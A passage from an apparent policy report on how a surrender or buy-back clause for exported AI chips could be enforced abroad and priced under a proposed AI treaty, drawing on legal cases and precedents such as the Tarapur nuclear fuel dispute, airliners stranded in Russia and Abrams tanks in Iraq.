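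Both could fail if a court decided that the private claim was really a government's. In the 1988 *Spycatcher* case, the British government sued in Australia to stop a former intelligence officer from publishing his memoirs. It relied partly on his contractual duty of confidence, but Australia's highest court refused to hear the claim because its real purpose was to protect the British government's interests. In an English case from the 1930s, a Spanish bank claimed securities belonging to the deposed king of Spain and lost because it was really asserting the rights of the Spanish Republic, which had confiscated his property. If Nvidia exercised its option only because the Commerce Department told it to, the Malaysian company's lawyers would cite both cases. A buy-back option that Nvidia could also use for its own commercial reasons would be easier to defend.

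Some judges have been more willing to help foreign governments. The trial judge in *Ortiz* thought English courts should enforce New Zealand's law out of respect for another country's heritage and in the hope that New Zealand would do the same for Britain. The Court of Appeal in *Barakat* agreed that there is no blanket ban on enforcing foreign public law and that it would be wrong to bar claims like Iran's. When Britain brought its *Spycatcher* claim in New Zealand, Sir Robin Cooke wrote in *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd* (1988) that it would be "anachronistic" for courts to deny themselves the power to protect a friendly state's security.

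Cooke's view is the best the United States could hope for, because an AI treaty would concern security. But the *Barakat* court relied on a cultural property convention that more than 100 states, including Britain and Iran, had ratified. A Malaysian judge would find it hard to say that public policy favored a treaty Malaysia had declined to join.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The nearest precedent for a government trying to impose new export terms on goods already abroad is the American campaign against a Soviet gas pipeline. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign firms using American technology under license, even if they had signed their Soviet contracts before the first sanctions.

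One of those subsidiaries was Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent. It had agreed to sell geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to a French company that was supplying the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver because of the American rules, and the buyer sued. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the president of the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. He found that Sensor was a Dutch company regardless of who owned it, and that neither American security nor effects inside the United States could justify applying the embargo to it.

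A lawyer for the Malaysian company could rely on *Sensor*, but the cases differ in two ways. The geophones were not American goods, and Sensor had never promised its buyer that it would obey future US embargoes. The Malaysian company would have received American chips after agreeing in writing to give them up.

How much that agreement matters has long been disputed. Voetelink thinks America's allies usually tolerate its reexport rules because foreign buyers consent to them. The buyers sign certificates or contracts that contain the rules, so in his view they are bound mainly by their own signatures. He admits that customers who depend on American suppliers may have little choice. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982), a formal protest against the pipeline rules, took the opposite view. It called such clauses a misuse of freedom of contract that lets a government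 get around the limits on its own jurisdiction, and argued that a company cannot sign away its home state's right to object.

Both positions can be right, because they concern different parties. The Malaysian company's signature is good evidence against the company in a contract dispute, but it does not bind the Malaysian government, which did not sign and could forbid the company to comply.

France did much the same in 1982. Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, had built compressors for the pipeline, and its parent passed on instructions not to ship them. On August 23, the French government issued a requisition order that required Dresser-France to complete its contract (Perlow, 1983, *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*). Three days later, dockworkers loaded the compressors onto a ship bound for the Soviet Union while French police supervised.

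The United States could not stop the ship, so it punished Dresser-France the same afternoon by cutting the company off from all American goods and technology. The Commerce Secretary estimated that such orders would cost Dresser-France and three other European companies between $75 million and $600 million each over three years. American companies would also lose about $600 million. Within weeks Reagan narrowed the orders to oil and gas equipment, partly to spare a struggling British firm, and in November he dropped the sanctions.

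For AI chips, this shows that a host government can requisition the hardware if it thinks the United States has gone too far. It also shows that pressure can quickly backfire on the country applying it, especially when the targets are allies.

### Blocking statutes in Europe

Several governments responded to American rules of this kind with blocking statutes. Britain's 1980 statute lets ministers forbid companies from complying with foreign orders that damage British trading interests.

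The European Union's Blocking Regulation of 1996 is broader. It forbids companies in the EU from complying with certain foreign laws, bars courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies recover losses from anyone who harms them by applying those laws. But it covers only the laws listed in its annex, which still appear to be American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A Swedish data center that returned its chips under a US license condition would not break the regulation as it stands.

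The European Commission can add laws to the annex, and it has done so quickly. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, the Commission adopted an updated list on June 6, which took effect two months later. Under the sample clause's 60-day deadline, the chips might leave shortly before a similar update could stop them. A government that objected strongly could act sooner by using its own export controls or a requisition order, as France did.

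Companies have been caught between American sanctions and European law. The Dutch software company Exact stopped distributing its product to Cuba after an American investment firm bought the company, and a Dutch court ordered it to resume, according to De Brauw's *Terminating contracts due to US sanctions* (2019). In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed American law, it must prove otherwise. The court also told national judges to consider whether forcing the company to continue would cause it disproportionate losses, which gives companies with large American businesses a possible defence.

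In December 2023 the EU also gained an Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets it impose tariffs and other trade restrictions on a country that uses economic pressure to interfere with European policy. If the United States threatened to cut off European data centers that kept their chips, the EU could treat the threat as coercion.

### China's laws and its questions for Nvidia

China has built a similar set of laws faster. In January 2021, its Ministry of Commerce adopted blocking rules against foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from dealing with third countries. That June, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law went further and forbade anyone to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organizations. A Chinese company harmed by a violation can sue the company that committed it. In March 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed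 regulations for applying the law, including which kinds of property officials can seize or freeze.

In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that anyone who enforced or helped enforce the measure might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If Nvidia followed US instructions to exercise a buy-back option against a data center in Shanghai, it would presumably face the same accusation and a lawsuit from its customer.

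The United States also could not easily avoid Chinese courts by switching the chips off. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The agency noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and it cited claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch and argued publicly that building one would help hackers. In August, Chinese authorities reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20.

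In that episode, Nvidia said the feature did not exist. A published surrender clause that allowed remote shutdown, as paragraph 6 of the sample does, would confirm the suspicion. Some Chinese buyers would turn to Huawei, and others might buy American chips and try to disable the feature. Either way, the clause would cover fewer working chips than the export figures suggested.

China could still cooperate. The MIRI draft treaty relies on China to help lead the coalition, and as a member China would have to consolidate its own clusters. Chinese officials would then collect the chips under Chinese law. In general, a clause is easiest to enforce abroad in countries that have joined the treaty, because their governments have their own duty to act. In other countries, the clause may be the only legal basis for asking for the chips.

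### What would improve the odds

An agreement with the host government, signed before the chips arrive, would remove most of these obstacles. Malaysia could promise to allow inspections, to issue export permits when the trigger occurs and to use its police if an owner refuses. American arms sales involve similar promises. A foreign government that buys weapons from the United States agrees by contract not to pass them on without American consent and to let American officials check how it uses them. Nuclear supply agreements can go further and give the supplier a right to demand the material back.

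A Malaysian judge could not enforce surrender under the agreement alone, because in Malaysia, as in Britain, a treaty does not change people's rights until parliament passes a law to carry it out. That law should order owners of covered chips to obey a surrender request, name the agency that collects the chips and set the compensation. As the law of the place where the chips are, it could also transfer title to them, which no American statute could do.

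English law on stolen heritage shows how much difference this can make. In 1918 an English court refused to stop the sale of private papers from the Medici archives, although their export from Italy had been illegal. From 1994, while Britain belonged to the EU, regulations gave other member states a right to recover illegally exported national treasures. The Court of Appeal in *Barakat* thought these regulations would probably have covered the Medici papers. Governments have made similar exceptions for taxes by agreeing to collect one another's tax debts.

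If the host government will not sign anything, an arbitration clause in the sales contract is the next best option. More than 170 countries, including Malaysia and China, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. An award can order a party to return goods, not just to pay money. So if the Malaysian company refused to honor Nvidia's buy-back option, Nvidia could bring the case before arbitrators in Singapore, then ask a court in Kuala Lumpur to enforce the award.

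A court may refuse to enforce an arbitration award that conflicts with its country's public policy, and a blocking order would give it a reason to do so. Arbitration also often takes more than a year. Emergency arbitrators can issue an interim order within weeks, but an order to keep the chips in place and admit an inspector is more realistic at that stage than one to ship them abroad. Such an order would still be useful, because it is hard to train a model secretly on an inspected cluster.

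The last source of leverage is whatever the company has, or hopes to get, from the United States. For example, the contract could require the company to place a deposit in an American bank and forfeit the money if it kept the chips. At $30,000 each, the 1,000 chips would cost $30 million. A deposit of a few million dollars might be enough to make an owner cooperate if a treaty had already lowered the chips' value, but it would do little to sway an owner who expected computing to become scarce and expensive.

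The threat of losing future supply is weaker. Without replacements and repairs, the cluster would shrink, but only over several years. A treaty that ended chip sales would also give the company more reason to keep the chips it had.

### Radar on Leyte

If the chips do leave Malaysia, the owner may want compensation. An earlier American recovery of sensitive equipment shows when the US government could owe it. In September 1946, two former American airmen bought surplus supplies at an air depot on the Philippine island of Leyte for $400,001. A father and son in Hong Kong provided most of the money. The buyers transferred the goods to a new company, whose employees found classified military radar that December. The Air Force had left it among the supplies by mistake.

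The company hoped to sell the radar to the Chinese Nationalist air force and asked American officials for clearance. The officials wanted the radar back and offered ordinary communications equipment in exchange, ton for ton, but the company refused. The radar was in a newly independent country, so the Americans could not simply collect it. In July 1947, at the suggestion of US representatives, the Philippine government banned the export of everything in the depot. The company soon promised in writing not to sell the radar, and the Philippines lifted the ban on the other goods. An American captain took charge of the radar on October 13, and the company later signed it over while reserving the right to sue.

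In *Turney v. United States* (1953), the Court of Claims held that this was a taking. Judge Madden reasoned that the United States had asked for the embargo, that the Philippines had naturally agreed, and that this had put "irresistible pressure" on the company. He also rejected the government's argument that the Fifth Amendment does not require compensation for property taken in a foreign country.

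The amount was harder to settle. The company's trustee wanted $287,228, while the government calculated $7,365.50. Madden awarded $75,000 plus interest. The embargo had left the radar nearly worthless to its owner, but the government had gained equipment it would otherwise have had to buy. He added that if the government had only wanted to keep the radar out of the wrong hands, and had gained nothing financially, it might have been fair to limit payment to the owner's loss.

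That remark could affect how much the United States would owe for chips taken under an AI treaty. If it stored the Malaysian company's chips in a warehouse, it could argue that it owed only what they were worth to an owner who could no longer use them freely. If it used the chips for Defense Department work, the owner could claim a share of the benefit.

*Turney v. United States* is weaker authority against a government that has reserved its rights, because the Leyte contract guaranteed title and contained no right to take anything back. Even so, Chief Judge Jones, dissenting in part, thought that the sale rested on a shared mistake and that officials had no power to sell the radar. In a later dispute over surplus equipment, *Dubin v. United States*, the court awarded a buyer only its direct expenses. A surrender clause would give the government a better argument than mistake or lack of authority,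 because the buyer would have known from the start that the government could recall the chips.

To bring a claim, the Malaysian company would first need a substantial connection to the United States, as *Atamirzayeva* shows. *Turney* may differ because two Americans were behind the Leyte company. The Malaysian company would also have to show that the United States was responsible for the taking. In *Langenegger v. United States* (1985), an American who owned part of a coffee plantation in El Salvador argued that the United States had pushed the Salvadoran government into the land reform that took his property. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because allies routinely try to persuade each other.

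So the US government would run little risk if it persuaded Malaysia to pass its own surrender law and Malaysian officials kept the chips in a facility there, but more if American officers collected the chips and flew them to Texas.

### Claims against the host government

An owner who cannot sue the United States can still sue the government that seized the chips. Malaysia's constitution requires adequate compensation when the state compulsorily acquires property. In Europe, owners can also go to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the protection of possessions in the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. The court asks whether the government struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights, and it would give heavy weight to whether the buyer had notice of the clause.

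In *Fredin v. Sweden* (1991), a couple had invested in a gravel pit that they operated under an old permit. A 1973 law let officials revoke such permits after ten years to protect nature, and in 1984 officials revoked the couple's permit without compensating them. The court found no violation of property rights. The couple had invested after the law changed, so they could not reasonably have expected to keep digging for long, and officials had given them about three years to close the pit.

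The court went further in *Depalle v. France* (2010). Louis Depalle had owned a house on the Brittany coast since 1960, but it stood on public land that he occupied under temporary permits. The permits allowed the state to end the arrangement and have the site cleared without compensation. The state eventually did so, and the court upheld an order that he demolish the house at his own expense, noting that he had always known the permits were temporary.

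Although Depalle lost the house completely, the court treated the case as control of the use of property, not deprivation. A European government could therefore argue that moving chips to a monitored site, under terms the owner had accepted, is a milder form of control. It could also cite *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005). Ireland had impounded an airliner that a Turkish company was leasing from Yugoslavia's national airline, because United Nations sanctions and a European regulation required it. The company had done nothing wrong and lost about three years of a four-year lease, but the court found no violation.

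Outright surrender would be harder to justify, because Depalle's house stood on public land and the Fredins kept their land. When a state takes ownership of property, the Strasbourg court normally expects it to pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. But since *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the court has accepted that an important public purpose can justify paying less than full market value. It might therefore accept the sample clause's price of $250,000 for chips worth $350,000, even if an American court rejected it.

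Foreign investors can also use investment treaties to take a host government to international arbitration. A Malaysian company cannot use such a treaty against Malaysia, but a British shareholder in the data center might be able to. A treaty with the United States would not help much, since tribunals usually require the investment to be in the country being sued.

Arbitrators have given great weight to what investors knew. Methanex, a Canadian company, made methanol, an ingredient of a gasoline additive that California banned because it was polluting drinking water. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), the company claimed about $970 million. The tribunal ruled that a nondiscriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. Methanex had no such promise, and it had entered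 a market where it was well known that officials often restricted chemicals. A chip investor whose contract contains a surrender clause is in a worse position than Methanex, because the only specific commitment is the investor's own promise to surrender the chips.

But California did not take over Methanex's factories. When Costa Rica expropriated American-owned land for a national park, the tribunal in *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000) held that the environmental purpose did not affect the duty to pay, and it awarded $16 million. Host governments will know of such awards, so before Malaysia agrees to take title to chips at Washington's request, it will want the agreement to settle which government pays if an investor wins.

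## What happened when exported or leased goods were recalled?

Nuclear suppliers, aircraft lessors and the US military have sent goods abroad on terms meant to let them recover the goods or control who has them. These terms have a poor record when the host government objects. The United States appears never to have used its statutory right to demand the return of nuclear exports. Western lessors lost more than 400 airliners in Russia in 2022, even though they owned the planes and Russia had joined a treaty protecting them. Recall went better in Iraq, where the government wanted continued American help with its tanks.

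### The right of return in nuclear trade

American companies can export reactors and reactor fuel only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the agreement to include a right of return, unless the other country is a recognized nuclear-weapon state. The United States can then demand back the materials and equipment it supplied, and any plutonium made with them, if the country detonates a nuclear device or ends an agreement for inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

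The president can exempt an agreement from these requirements on national security grounds. No agreement now in force relies on that power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025), although a 2006 law let the president waive some other requirements for India.

The statute sets no price, deadline or procedure for a return. The US-India agreement, which took effect in December 2008, adds such terms, and they mostly favor the country holding the goods. Under Article 14, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), either government can end the agreement on one year's written notice if it gives reasons, and can then ask for its exports back. The article does not mention nuclear tests, and in that respect the right is broader than the statute requires.

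Recalling the items would be slow. Suppose India tested a weapon on March 1, 2030, and the United States gave notice that day. The two governments would have to consult and consider whether India had acted because of a changed security environment or a similar step by another state. The United States could stop new exports once it decided the talks had failed. It would have until March 1, 2031 to give India a list of the items it wanted back.

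Before removing anything, the United States would have to consult India again, paying special attention to keeping India's reactors running. The two sides would also have to agree on quantities, methods and compensation. Before the items left, the United States would pay their fair market value plus the costs incurred because of the removal. India could argue that those costs include the electricity it would lose. The agreement provides only for negotiation, so no arbitrator could settle that dispute.

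The same agreement promises American support for an Indian fuel reserve and help in finding other suppliers if deliveries stop. A spokesperson for India's ruling party suggested in 2008 that such a reserve would keep the reactors running if other countries cut off supplies after a nuclear test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In written answers released that September, the State Department told Congress that the promises covered only disruptions that were not India's fault. Squassoni (2008), in *Minding the Gaps*, found that American and Indian officials disagreed about the consequences of a test, and urged other supplier countries to rule out further exports if India tested.

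The chief American negotiator, Nicholas Burns, insisted that the agreement fully preserved the right of return. But in *Briefing on Status of US-India Civil Nuclear Deal*, Burns (2007) also described that right as protection against a worst case he hoped would never occur. By June 2012 American companies had not started nuclear trade with India, so there was nothing to send back under the new terms.

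A surrender clause for chips could not work on this one-year timetable, which is three times the 120 days in the MIRI draft treaty and a quarter of the four years over which the sample clause's price falls to zero. Paying before removal would reassure owners, but a formula would have to set the price, because a host government that had to agree to the amount could keep the chips by refusing every offer.

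The United States has recovered nuclear fuel without having to invoke a right of return when the other country wanted to be rid of it. Under a program that began in 1996, it offered to take back spent fuel containing American uranium from research reactors in about 40 countries. Richer countries paid a fee, and the United States covered the cost for poorer ones.

### The fuel at Tarapur

The United States came nearest to a contested nuclear recall at Tarapur, a power station near Bombay with two reactors built by General Electric. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would sell India all of the station's enriched uranium for 30 years, and India would use no other fuel there. The agreement appears in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971).

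India owned the fuel it bought, but the United States could require it to return the fuel and equipment if it broke its promises about peaceful use and inspection and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time. That provision did not include a price. Under a separate provision, if the governments could not agree on terms for IAEA inspections, either could end the agreement, and the United States could take back the fuel at its current domestic price. This second provision became irrelevant in January 1971, when both governments signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA.

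India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, so the test did not clearly break any promise about Tarapur. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told senators in 1980 that, as far as his department knew, India had met its obligations under the 1963 agreement. A clause that covered only the Tarapur fuel and equipment gave the United States no obvious right to act on what India did at another site.

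Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made the right of return a standard term. After a grace period, the act also ended fuel exports to countries that did not accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. India refused these inspections. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected licenses for another 38 tons of Tarapur fuel, and President Carter overruled it the next month.

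Christopher's explanation in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) shows that the United States had little control by then. It had already shipped more than 200 tons of fuel. India considered itself bound by the agreement only while deliveries continued, so if they stopped, it might extract plutonium from the spent fuel, end the inspections or pass the fuel to another country. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, testified that the spent fuel held over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium and called it "a kind of hostage." He doubted that shipping more fuel would achieve much, because the agreement and all American rights under it would expire in 1993 anyway.

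The House voted to block the fuel shipments, but the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46, and they were the last the United States made. In 1982 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the upper house of India's parliament that the United States had said it could supply no more fuel (Rajya Sabha, 1982). France then supplied the fuel under the terms of the American agreement, and China and Russia later supplied the station too.

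The agreement was due to expire on October 24, 1993. Kanavi (1993) reported that Indian negotiators had returned from Washington that month still deadlocked with the United States over the fuel. *US lifts embargo*, a press report in India Environment Portal, said the United States had not removed the spent fuel. India Environment Portal's *India should have right to reprocess spent fuel* reported that, years later, an Indian official complained that a large volume had piled up, which India could neither reprocess nor send back. None of the 200 tons seems to have returned to the United States. But India agreed in 1994 to new IAEA inspections at Tarapur, so monitoring continued after the right of return ended.

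### Airliners in Russia

Aircraft lessors had much better legal protection in Russia than the United States had in India. A lessor buys an airliner, keeps title and rents it to an airline for several years. If the airline stops paying, the lessor needs to move the plane to another customer. One country must remove the plane from its aircraft register before another can add it, and the plane may need permission to leave.

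The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol, which Russia joined, give lessors a way to recover planes from airlines that default. When the lease begins, the airline signs an irrevocable deregistration and export request authorization, or IDERA, and files it with the aviation authority that registered the plane. If the airline later defaults, the lessor can use the IDERA to require the authority to deregister the plane and allow its export, without the airline's cooperation. An IDERA is very close to a surrender clause because the holder consents in advance and the government that keeps the register has promised to honor that consent.

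After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned the leasing of aircraft to Russian airlines and gave lessors until March 28 to end existing leases. Many of the world's largest lessors operate from Ireland and had to comply, so they terminated the leases and demanded their planes back.

Russia moved faster. Its aviation agency advised airlines to stop flying leased planes abroad from March 6, because lessors could have them seized at foreign airports. The government banned aircraft exports from March 10, twelve days after the European sanctions took effect. On March 14 President Putin signed a law that let airlines put foreign-owned planes on the Russian register and keep flying them at home.

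Most of the planes were on the registers of Bermuda and Ireland, which suspended their airworthiness certificates. Russia put planes on its own register too, although international aviation law forbids registering a plane in two countries at once. Lessors could use an IDERA to take a plane off the Bermuda register, but not to recover it from Russia.

More than 400 leased aircraft worth around $10 billion were stranded in Russia. AerCap, the largest lessor, had 135 planes and 14 spare engines with Russian airlines when it ended the leases. It recovered 22 planes and three engines and wrote off $2.7 billion. Lessors had the most success recovering planes that were outside Russia when the leases ended.

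The rest of the recovery has been in money. In September 2023 AerCap received $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 planes and five engines that it had leased to Aeroflot and a subsidiary. Other lessors reached similar settlements, for which Russia drew on its National Wealth Fund. In effect, the Russian side bought the planes it had kept, perhaps because Russian airlines wanted clear title. This suggests that even a hostile government may pay for seized goods.

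Lessors also sued their own insurers. On June 11, 2025, Mr Justice Butcher of the High Court in London ruled for six groups of lessors whose claims had originally totaled more than $4 billion. He held that the export ban had caused them to lose their planes on March 10, 2022, so the loss fell under their cover for war and government seizure, not their general policies. AerCap won about $1 billion, well below what it had sought under its general policy, because its war cover had a lower limit.

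To make surrender more enforceable abroad, the previous section suggested leasing the chips and getting the host government's agreement first. The lessors had done both. These steps can still help, because Cape Town remedies work routinely in countries that follow the treaty. But an agreement with the host government protects the owner only as long as that government thinks the relationship is worth preserving, and Russia, under heavy sanctions, had little left to lose by breaking the agreement.

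The sample clause gives 60 days' notice, five times as long as Russia took to close its borders to the planes.

### American tanks in Iraq

Iraq bought 140 Abrams tanks from the United States, with deliveries starting in 2010. Under the usual terms of American arms sales, it could not pass them to anyone else without US consent. If a buyer breaks these terms, the United States can stop further sales and support, but the terms do not require the buyer to return misused weapons.

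During the war against the Islamic State, some tanks reached militias that had fought alongside the Iraqi army. US inspectors general reported in early 2018 that Iranian-backed groups had obtained as many as nine. US officials pressed the Iraqi government to recover the tanks. General Dynamics, which maintained the tanks for Iraq, reportedly suspended work at the main maintenance base around the same time.

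The Iraqi army got at least some of the tanks back over the following months, and American contractors later resumed support. Neither government published what the recovery cost. It is hard to know how much the suspension contributed, because Iraq's government had its own reasons for wanting heavy weapons out of the militias' hands and officials were also pressing it diplomatically.

Still, the threat was credible. The Abrams's turbine engine needs frequent skilled work and American parts, so Iraq stood to lose the use of well over a hundred tanks for the sake of nine. The government could also comply without humiliation, since the tanks went back to Iraq's own army. A request to ship them to the United States would surely have been harder to accept.

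### American ships under foreign flags

After the Second World War, American companies moved many merchant ships to the registers of Panama, Liberia and Honduras, where taxes and wages were lower. The US government had to approve the transfer of an American ship, and it often required the owner to agree to sell or charter the ship to the United States on request in an emergency, on the terms that applied to requisitioned American ships. Military planners called these ships the "effective US-controlled" fleet, which included several hundred ships at its height.

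The condition resembles a surrender clause in an export license. American law also allows the government to requisition ships that US citizens own under foreign flags, but the government does not appear to have called up these ships in large numbers since 1945, so nobody knows how many owners would have complied.

There were reasons to doubt that foreign-flag ships could be relied on in wartime. In October 1941, Panama's government refused to let American-owned ships on its register carry guns to defend against German submarines. A coup removed the president within days, and his successor reversed the policy. In 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Liberia's president barred Liberian-flagged ships from carrying arms to the region. An American owner willing to carry them would have had to break Liberian law. In the 1991 Gulf War, some crews on chartered foreign-flag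 ships refused to enter the war zone.

The fleet also shrank after a 1986 tax law removed much of the advantage of owning foreign-flag ships through American companies. Many owners sold their ships or stopped ordering new ones, and the promise to serve in an emergency was of little use once the ships belonged to someone else. A chip regulator could face the same problem if a surrender clause covered only American-owned data centers abroad and foreign firms could buy similar chips without that clause.

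### What made the difference

| Goods | Right agreed in advance | Trigger | What the host state did | Recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel at Tarapur | Return after an uncorrected breach | Apparently not met by the 1974 test | Kept the fuel and tied its promises to further supply | None known of over 200 tons | Years of dispute; no payment for return |
| Airliners in Russia | Title, treaty remedies and signed IDERAs | Leases ended under sanctions | Banned exports and re-registered the planes | AerCap got back 22 of 135 | About $10 billion of planes stranded |
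| Abrams tanks in Iraq | Ban on transfer without US consent | Tanks reached militias | Took tanks back from the militias | At least some of up to nine | Not published |
| US-owned ships under foreign flags | Owner's promise to sell or charter | No large call since 1945 | Liberia barred arms cargoes in 1973 | Not tested | Not known |

Iraq differs from the other cases mainly because its government stood to lose American support, which it wanted to keep and no other country could readily replace. India could turn to France for fuel, and Russian airlines kept most of their planes flying with parts stripped from other aircraft or bought through third countries.

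Detailed drafting did not make up for weak leverage. The aircraft leases had by far the most complete terms of the four and still failed, while the Iraqi tanks came back even though their terms did not require it. Good drafting did help the lessors seek compensation, because title and insurance gave them a basis for claims.

Chips would be easier to ship than any of these goods. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers holding the Malaysian company's 1,000 chips would weigh roughly 16 tonnes, which one large truck could carry. They need no radiation shielding, runway or crew. But an owner could also move them to an unmarked warehouse overnight. An airliner is harder to hide, and an airline earns money from it by flying it to places where a lessor may be able to seize it, whereas a server's owner can earn money from it for years without moving it.

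A host would gain more from delaying the return of chips than of aircraft. An airliner can fly for 25 years, so a lessor that recovers one after a three-year dispute still has a valuable asset. A chip would have lost most of its market value by then, and the host would have used it when it was most useful. Old chips would still matter to a treaty, though, because their owner can pool them for a banned training run.

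Withholding maintenance may have worked in Iraq, but at the 9% annual failure rate that McNulty gives, a cluster of 1,000 chips would still have about 910 working after one year without repairs and 750 after three. A threat to withhold future chips would matter more to an operator that wanted the next generation. The United States lost this kind of leverage at Tarapur when other countries supplied uranium instead. American chips would be harder to replace than American uranium because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. That advantage would last only if Taiwan also refused supply, and China's own chipmakers would limit it.

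These cases also support relocating chips within the host country rather than returning them to the United States. Russia stopped the planes at its border, while Iraq accepted a recovery that left the tanks with its own army. If Malaysia had an approved monitored facility near Kuala Lumpur, the company's chips would not have to cross a border, and Malaysia would keep the computing power. India never returned the Tarapur fuel but let inspectors keep monitoring it, so the clause could also require the owner to admit inspectors wherever the chips were until the move was complete.

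## How could a surrender clause be priced and made to work?

Whether the Malaysian company gives up its 1,000 chips will depend heavily on how the payment compares with what it could earn by keeping or selling them. A low surrender price saves the government less than it seems to, because buyers take it into account when they buy chips and owners have a reason to hide them. The most workable design is probably to make relocation the normal duty and let the government buy the chips, at close to market value, only if relocation fails. The terms would still not cover chips sold before they took effect, and officials would need inspectors to confirm that an owner had complied.

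### Who pays when the price is too low?

Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, or $30 million in all, under a clause that lowers the surrender price evenly to zero over five years (the sample clause uses four). If the government orders surrender after two years, it pays three-fifths of the purchase price, or $18 million, even if the chips would sell for $22 million that day.

The company bears the $4 million gap at first. If it is American and had to accept the license, a court might well award it the $4 million plus interest, since a compulsory discount is hard to defend under *Nollan*. A Malaysian company without a substantial connection to the United States would probably get nothing from an American court. A buyer who freely accepted the clause in return for a discount would also have a weak case, because the discount was already some compensation for the gap.

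Buyers will try to pass the expected loss back to the seller. A buyer who sees a 10% chance of losing $4 million after two years has an expected loss of $400,000, and should offer that much less for the chips, or $29.6 million. Discounted at 8% a year, the expected loss is worth about $343,000 today. A buyer who also expects even odds of recovering the $4 million in court would ask for half that discount, before legal costs. The seller might refuse. If chips are scarce and every supplier's chips carry the clause, the buyer will pay most of the $400,000 itself.

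A surrendering owner also loses more than the chips. If the company is left with $10 million of power contracts and idle cooling equipment, its expected loss rises to $1.4 million, almost 5% of the purchase price.

If the government pays buyers at the outset to accept a discounted fixed price, it saves nothing on average. If the trigger has a 10% chance of occurring, paying $400,000 at the outset and $18 million when it occurs has an expected cost of $2.2 million, the same as promising the full $22 million with nothing at the outset. The fixed price still avoids an argument during an emergency over what the chips are worth. But if nervous buyers put the chance at 20%, they will want $800,000 at the outset, and the fixed price will cost the government more on average.

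### Are these numbers realistic?

The $30,000 price is about right for one chip. Scher and colleagues' figures imply $31,000, while Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. In the larger smuggling cases listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), manufacturers' prices work out at roughly $25,000 to $37,500 per chip. But newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, and in the largest of those cases the price per H100-equivalent was only about $18,000. A clause should therefore use the price the buyer paid rather than a fixed sum per H100-equivalent.

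Writing the chips down over five years also fits large owners' accounting practices. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, while Meta used five and a half years for most servers and Alphabet used six. But these schedules only spread a cost over time and aren't forecasts of what a used chip will sell for.

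A better check is the cost of buying the same computing power new. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that growth continued, the 1,000 chips would compare with new ones as follows.

| Years since purchase | Payment under the clause | Cost of equal computing in new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24 million | $20.1 million |
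| 2 | $18 million | $13.5 million |
| 3 | $12 million | $9.1 million |
| 4 | $6 million | $6.1 million |
| 5 | Nothing | $4.1 million |

On these figures, the example's $22 million market value looks too high, and the owner would gain from the clause for the first three years. However, used chips can hold their value when computing is scarce. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that hourly rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. A premium of that size would raise $13.5 million to $17.6 million, just under the $18 million payment. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

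The treaty's ban on large training runs would lower chip prices, though an end to chip production could raise them. When the government takes property for a project, courts usually ignore changes in value that the project caused, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Miller* (1943). An owner would argue that the treaty is such a project. The government would reply that the training ban was ordinary regulation and had lowered the chips' value before any taking. A clause can avoid some of this dispute by setting the valuation date in advance, perhaps the day before governments publish the treaty text.

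The payment should never reach zero, because old chips still matter to a treaty. A minimum of 10% of the purchase price, $3 million in this example, would give owners a reason to surrender them. Beyond this minimum, the government could pay the scheduled amount immediately and let the owner sue for the difference if the chips' market value is higher. The hydropower formula pays the lower of investment and fair value, so the owner would bear any fall in price without gaining from a rise.

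### Five designs for the duty

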